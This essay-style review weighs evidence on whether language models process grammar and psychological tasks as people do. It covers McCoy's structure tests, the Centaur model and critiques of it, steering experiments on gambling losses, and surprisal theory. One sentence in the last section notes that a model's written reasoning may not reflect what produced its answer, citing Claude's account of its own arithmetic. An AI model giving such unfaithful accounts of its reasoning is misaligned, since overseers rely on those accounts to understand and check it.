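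McCoy and colleagues also ran a version of Evans's test inside the networks. A network might combine a code for "cats" with a code for "subject", like the 20 rules, or have a separate code for "cats as subject", like the 100. The researchers left some combinations out when they fitted the formula, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested the formula on those combinations. If the network had an unrelated code for each combination, the formula would place the missing items no better than chance, which is one in six when three items are missing. It did much better than this in nearly all cases, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

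The networks themselves had been trained on these combinations, so this differs from teaching Evans's speaker a new name. Kim and Linzen had earlier found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for combinations it was trained on. Such a network would resemble the 20-rule speaker internally but fail Evans's behavioural test.

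The study also does not explain how GPT-OSS finds the subject of a sentence, because the researchers worked out each word's role themselves. A formula may also make distinctions that the network does not, since roles counted from both ends can imitate roles counted from only one.

The structure that the formula finds also depends on which token is examined. McCoy and colleagues examined how seven language models represent the full stop at the end of a sentence, which carries information about the whole sentence. Roles based on word order fitted this representation much better than grammatical roles did. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, a program trained to reconstruct sentences from the full stop succeeded 71% of the time when given the model's own values and 96% of the time when given the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic structure but implements it only approximately.

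### Grammar and ants

Piantadosi seems to treat behaviour differently in his two papers. In *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience*, he and Gallistel use a proof to derive an ant's internal structure from its behaviour. In his paper on language models, he calls the argument inductive and says the models almost certainly do not work as Chomsky's theories describe.

The two positions are compatible if claims about structure are kept separate from claims about mechanism. The reasoning about ants also applies to grammar. A system that always chooses the right verb must be in different states after "The niece of the senators" and "The nieces of the senators", because "is asleep" can follow only the first. In "The niece that the senators that the doctor knows admire is asleep", three nouns still lack their verbs after the word "doctor". Each noun can be singular or plural, so a person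 or a network that handled every combination would need at least eight different states at that point, as with two kinds of nested brackets.

If people and language models made exactly the same judgments about every sentence, they would share a minimal structure, just as two perfect ants would. Piantadosi similarly writes that hierarchy, and perhaps something like Chomsky's principles for pronouns, may exist in the models in a form that nobody has written down. Futrell and Mahowald hold a similar view, that linguistic theory can describe a real pattern in a speaker or a model even if no single part corresponds to it.

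But this reasoning also limits what the models' success can refute. If good judgments about grammar require certain distinctions, a successful model must make them too, so its success cannot show that linguists were wrong to describe them. It can count against claims that the distinctions must be innate, or that a learner needs explicit rules to acquire them. Piantadosi goes further and recommends the models' own principles, such as probability and memorised phrases, as the most promising ones for linguistics. That is a claim about how people process language, and no proof comparable to the ant proof supports it.

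Grammar also requires a larger idealisation than ant navigation does. An ant that walks home from 10 metres away makes only modest errors, but most readers lose track of the sentence about the niece, the senators and the doctor, which has only three nouns to match with verbs. To infer unlimited nesting from human behaviour, one has to attribute this failure to memory rather than grammar, as Block's imagined critic did for conversation. A language model that handled ten nested clauses perfectly would fit the idealised grammar better than any person does, and would therefore match human behaviour less well.

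## Language models in psychology experiments

A good model of a human reader should make human mistakes, such as losing track of a nested clause. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model designed to match people's behaviour, including their mistakes. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, and compiled Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Psych-101 presents each participant's whole session as text. In one experiment, for example, the text describes a tree, the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the points that followed. The researchers left Llama's own connections unchanged, added a small number of adjustable ones (0.15% of the total), and trained these to predict each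 choice from everything that came before it.

The measure of fit was the *negative log-likelihood*, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. A model that was certain of each actual choice would score 0, and a coin toss between two options scores 0.69. For participants left out of the training, Centaur averaged 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. A model would get these scores if it always gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

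*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the transcript.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data:

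| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling with three options | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because choices among more options are harder to predict.

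The researchers then compared Centaur's internal values with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's values, and tested it on scans not used for fitting. Centaur's values predicted brain activity better than Llama's. When people read sentences instead, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny and not statistically significant in any single layer.

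Binz and colleagues concluded that such models have "tremendous potential for guiding the development of cognitive theories". They presented turning Centaur into a unified theory of the mind as the next step. In one of their examples, Centaur only had to show which choices were predictable, and didn't have to work as people do. In an experiment on choosing between two products rated by four experts, they first tried a rule that counts positive ratings and lets the best expert break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A weighted average of the two parts of the rule predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

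### Predicting choices without the task

As with the tests of grammar, Centaur's good fit is evidence that it works the way people do only if a model that worked differently would probably have fitted less well. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by removing information from the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and comparing its scores with those of the cognitive models.

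In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. (Live Science later reported this as "Please choose option A".) In both conditions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. In the most extreme condition, they deleted everything except the participant's sequence of key presses, and Centaur still beat them on two of the four tasks.

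Suppose a participant presses J 80% of the time. A program that learns only this percentage, and nothing about what the keys do, will have an average negative log-likelihood of about 0.50 per choice. Lower is better, and a coin toss would score 0.69. People also tend to repeat or alternate their choices, which makes a sequence of choices even easier to predict.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The order to output J is weak evidence for this. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do, and the participant in the transcript kept pressing both keys despite the order, so the best prediction is that they will continue to ignore it. The condition with only key presses is more informative, because it shows that a model can score well on some tasks without any information about the task. Even so, Centaur did significantly better with the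 full transcript than in any of the altered conditions, so it does use some of the other information.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur beat cognitive models when it received no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices. People's choices do depend on their earlier ones, so a complete model should include this dependence. But this dependence also means that a good score may not reflect how people respond to the task itself. Success with new participants and new stories doesn't rule this out, since those transcripts also contained earlier choices.

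The Centaur team does not seem to have published a formal reply, and had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. When Centaur was released, Binz said it "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach, but enough to shift the burden of proof.

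In one experiment, people predicted the moves of other people or of an artificial player in simple games, and they did badly with the artificial player. Centaur had the same difficulty, predicting 64% of human moves and 35% of artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up on things that matter for human cognition. A shared weakness is better evidence of this than a shared success, because a very capable system would not have the weakness. But any system trained mostly on human choices might predict human players better, however it worked.

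### Predicting a person and acting like one

Centaur predicts each of a person's choices from everything that person did before. Namazova and colleagues asked what happens when it has to continue from its own choices instead. They explain the difference with a task in which one of two options is rewarded more often, until the odds switch without warning.

Suppose a person chooses the first option 55 times, notices the change in rewards, and then chooses the second option 45 times. A program that gives a 98% probability to whatever the person did last will correctly predict 98 of the last 99 choices. Its average score is 0.06, which is excellent. But when the program makes its own choices, it will switch about twice in 100 trials, at moments unrelated to the rewards, so it misses what the experiment was designed to measure.

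Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in such a task better than Llama did, but in some runs it never switched after the rewards changed, and Llama's own choices looked more like those of a standard computer model of a learner. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires people to discover a sorting rule that changes without notice. Centaur predicted people's choices on this test less well than a specialised model did, and it made many more errors than people do.

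A third task measures whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on this task and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues later found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur as it affects people. The two groups used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues estimated how much the chance to gain new information influenced Centaur's choices, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often it chose the better option.

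A model that gave exactly the right probabilities for a person's next choice after every possible history would also behave like a person when generating its own choices, because the probability of a whole series of choices is the product of the probabilities of each choice given the earlier ones. Centaur's probabilities are not that accurate, and an average score can hide the errors that matter, because people change their minds in only a few trials and Centaur's own choices can lead to histories that people rarely produce.

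Other critics tested abilities in which people have known limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics said it can recall more digits and respond faster than people can. These differences are evidence against the claim that Centaur works as people do, even if it predicts most of their choices.

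### A good score from the wrong information

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026) tried to reproduce Centaur's results with systems that nobody would consider models of the mind. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a system is human-like. They used the two-step task, in which a player chooses one of two rockets and then one of two aliens on the planet where it lands. Each rocket usually goes to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one.

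Psychologists use this task to separate two ways of learning. Suppose a rocket lands on the planet it rarely flies to, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, but one who knows where the rockets usually go and plans accordingly will take the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models instructions and a file from which a program retrieved information for each trial. They did not train the models on human choices. The last column converts each score into the constant probability that would produce it:

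| System | Score | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick without the outcomes | 0.67 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 without the outcomes | 0.69 | 50% |

With the file, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored between 0.55 and 0.56, close to Centaur's score. But the file listed where each rocket would land on each trial and which aliens would give treasure, which human players cannot know before they choose. When the researchers removed the current trial's outcomes, the two models they retested did hardly better than chance.

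Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are also not strictly comparable. They could not read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. They used a setting that should make a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the counts may partly reflect leftover randomness in the software.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models predict people as well as Centaur does on equal terms. It does support the researchers' broader argument that a score alone cannot show that a system works as people do, because a system can score better than a standard cognitive model by using information that no participant had.

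Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur's design with four requirements from theories of how people do the task. They gave it credit for keeping information available during a trial, but not for learning from each outcome as people do, planning with a map of the rockets, or having a limited memory. Centaur clearly differs from people in memory, but the judgment about planning is less secure. They based it on Centaur's general design without searching its internal values for such a map, and a transformer can work out new quantities from its input text without changing its connections.

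Their comparison with brain scans has a similar weakness. They showed the models an example of typical activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to produce values for each decision. The best model's values correlated with the real ones at 0.93, but a program that repeated the example every time might also do well, since some regions are usually more active than others. Binz and colleagues had instead measured how well Centaur's values predicted changes within each region, a test that a constant pattern would fail. That result is harder to dismiss, but Centaur and the brain respond to the same choices and rewards, so their activity could be correlated even if they process this information differently.

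### Settled and unsettled losses

Researchers can test for a human mechanism more directly by looking for the internal state that is supposed to cause the behaviour and changing it. Walsh and Barkett (2026) did this with the *realization effect* in *Representation Without Control*. A gambler who has lost 100 francs but is still playing has a *paper* loss, and tends to take more risks, apparently hoping to break even. Once the gambler hands over the money to settle the loss, it is *realized*, and the next bet tends to be more cautious.

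The researchers gave 25 language models short stories about gains and losses, then asked for a next bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. The stories affected the answers, but not in the way they affect people's. The models bet more after larger realized losses than after smaller ones, whereas people become more cautious after realizing a loss.

The models might still have represented whether a loss was settled. To find out, Walsh and Barkett recorded the internal values of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, for 756 pairs of stories that differed in this respect. They subtracted the average values for paper outcomes from those for realized ones, which gave a direction in the space of the network's possible activity. The realized story lay further along this direction in 91% of new pairs of the same kind, and in 81% of pairs whose stories also asked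 for a bet or an investment choice.

They then pushed Gemma's activity along this direction while it answered 648 such questions. If the direction controlled risk-taking, pushing towards "realized" and towards "paper" should have opposite effects:

| Push | Average change in bet (francs) | Average change in risk rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 towards paper | +11.8 | +0.09 |
| 50 towards realized | +7.2 | +0.01 |
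| 100 towards realized | +15.2 | −0.05 |
| 150 towards realized | +12.8 | −0.08 |

The bets rose slightly on average whichever way the researchers pushed the state, but the median change was zero in every case. The risk ratings moved in opposite directions at the extremes, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the state is readable but doesn't reliably control the model's choices. Gemma may carry information that a later step doesn't use, as with the second circuit for comparing pairs of objects.

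This is good evidence against a simple link between the direction and the bets. However, the researchers changed only one layer, at only the last position in the text, so Gemma could have used the same information elsewhere. To check that the push could affect anything, they also had Gemma label stories as paper or realized. Pushing towards "realized" raised the share of stories with that label from 14% to 20%, but Gemma's labels were hardly better than guesses even without a push, and a fault in the prompts had duplicated some instructions. The same test would be more informative in a model that showed the human effect, because researchers could then look for the internal state that produced it.

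### Reading times and word probabilities

Psychologists who study reading use language models for a different kind of prediction. People take longer to read unexpected words, and *Surprisal Theory* relates this delay to a word's probability:

difficulty of a word ∝ −log *p*(word | earlier words).

The quantity on the right is the word's *surprisal*. Suppose "hive" has a probability of ¼ and "nest" 1/32 as the next word in "He hated bees and feared encountering a …". Their surprisals in base 2 are 2 and 5, so "nest" should take longer to read.

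The formula contains only the probability, not the process that produced it. One reader might remember which words often follow one another, while another might work out the sentence's grammar and picture the scene. If both arrive at probabilities of ¼ and 1/32, the theory predicts the same reading times for both. Some researchers see this as an advantage, because the theory can be right whatever the reader's mental representations are. Marr would have placed such a theory at the computational level.

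In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to how researchers now test surprisal theory. Early versions of the theory took word probabilities from explicit grammars, so a good fit to reading data also supported a proposal about what readers do. Many recent studies take the probabilities from dozens of language models and treat the models as interchangeable, so a good fit shows that predictability matters but not how readers predict.

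Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three small networks, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, on 3,085 unfinished sentences for which people had supplied the last word. Pythia's final probabilities correlated most strongly with the share of people who chose each word, at 0.45. Pythia's and GPT-2's probabilities correlated with each other at 0.92. The researchers then converted the networks' intermediate values into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. In Pythia, the probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply at the end.

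These differences don't prove that the networks use different algorithms. A network could identify the likely word early but store it in a form that only the last layer makes readable, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think Pythia's gradual rise probably reflects how it codes words. But RoBERTa differs from the others regardless of the method used here, because it was trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides. Human readers usually don't see the rest of the sentence first, so even if RoBERTa's probabilities predicted reading times well, that wouldn't show that people read as it does. The same caution should apply to GPT-2, because more than one process can produce the same reading times, just as more than one can produce Sternberg's straight line.

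### Four stages of comparison

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, set out a method for deciding when a match between people and models can help explain human thinking. (*Foundation models* are large networks, including language models, that people can adapt to many tasks.) The method has four stages, which differ in how much access to the model they require:

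| Stage | What researchers do | Is behaviour enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapt the task | Put the human experiment into a form that the model can receive | Yes |
| Choose a link | Specify which property of the model corresponds to which human measure | It depends on the link |
| Evaluate the match | Compare the model with people, especially where theories disagree | Yes, unless the link uses internal values |
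| Compare models | Vary the design, training or size to find which features are necessary | Yes for existing models; removing parts requires access |

In one of their examples, people solve puzzles by finding the missing picture in a grid. To give the same puzzles to a language model, researchers first turn each picture into numbers for its shape, size and colour. They might then just ask the model for the answer, which requires no access to its internals. To compare its uncertainty with people's response times, they need the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, which companies don't always release. To test whether people see certain puzzles as similar because they represent them similarly, researchers need the model's internal values.

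A newer way to link models to people compares the length of the reasoning a model writes before answering with the time people take to answer. This requires only the text of the reasoning, if the company shows it. But Shah and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, as Claude's explanation of how it added numbers did.

The last stage contributes most to explaining behaviour. A single model that matches people shows only that a system of its kind can behave as they do. If several models match people, and only models with a certain feature do, that feature becomes a candidate explanation. Binz and colleagues' comparison of Centaur with Llama shows that training on human choices improves the fit, but it doesn't show which part of the resulting mechanism resembles a person's.

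Shah and colleagues also recommend testing models on a wider range of related findings, and mention Centaur as an example. Adding experiments helps only if they would expose a rival explanation. A shortcut based on earlier choices could help a model in nearly any experiment where people choose repeatedly, so more such experiments would not rule it out.

A more useful experiment would be one in which the shortcut gives the wrong prediction. Suppose participants press J 20 times because it earns points, and then read that J will now lose points. Most should switch at once, while a model that relied only on earlier choices would predict another J. Researchers could run this test without access to the model's internals, but if the model passed, they would need that access to find out whether it had updated a stored value for J or had learned a separate rule for such announcements.
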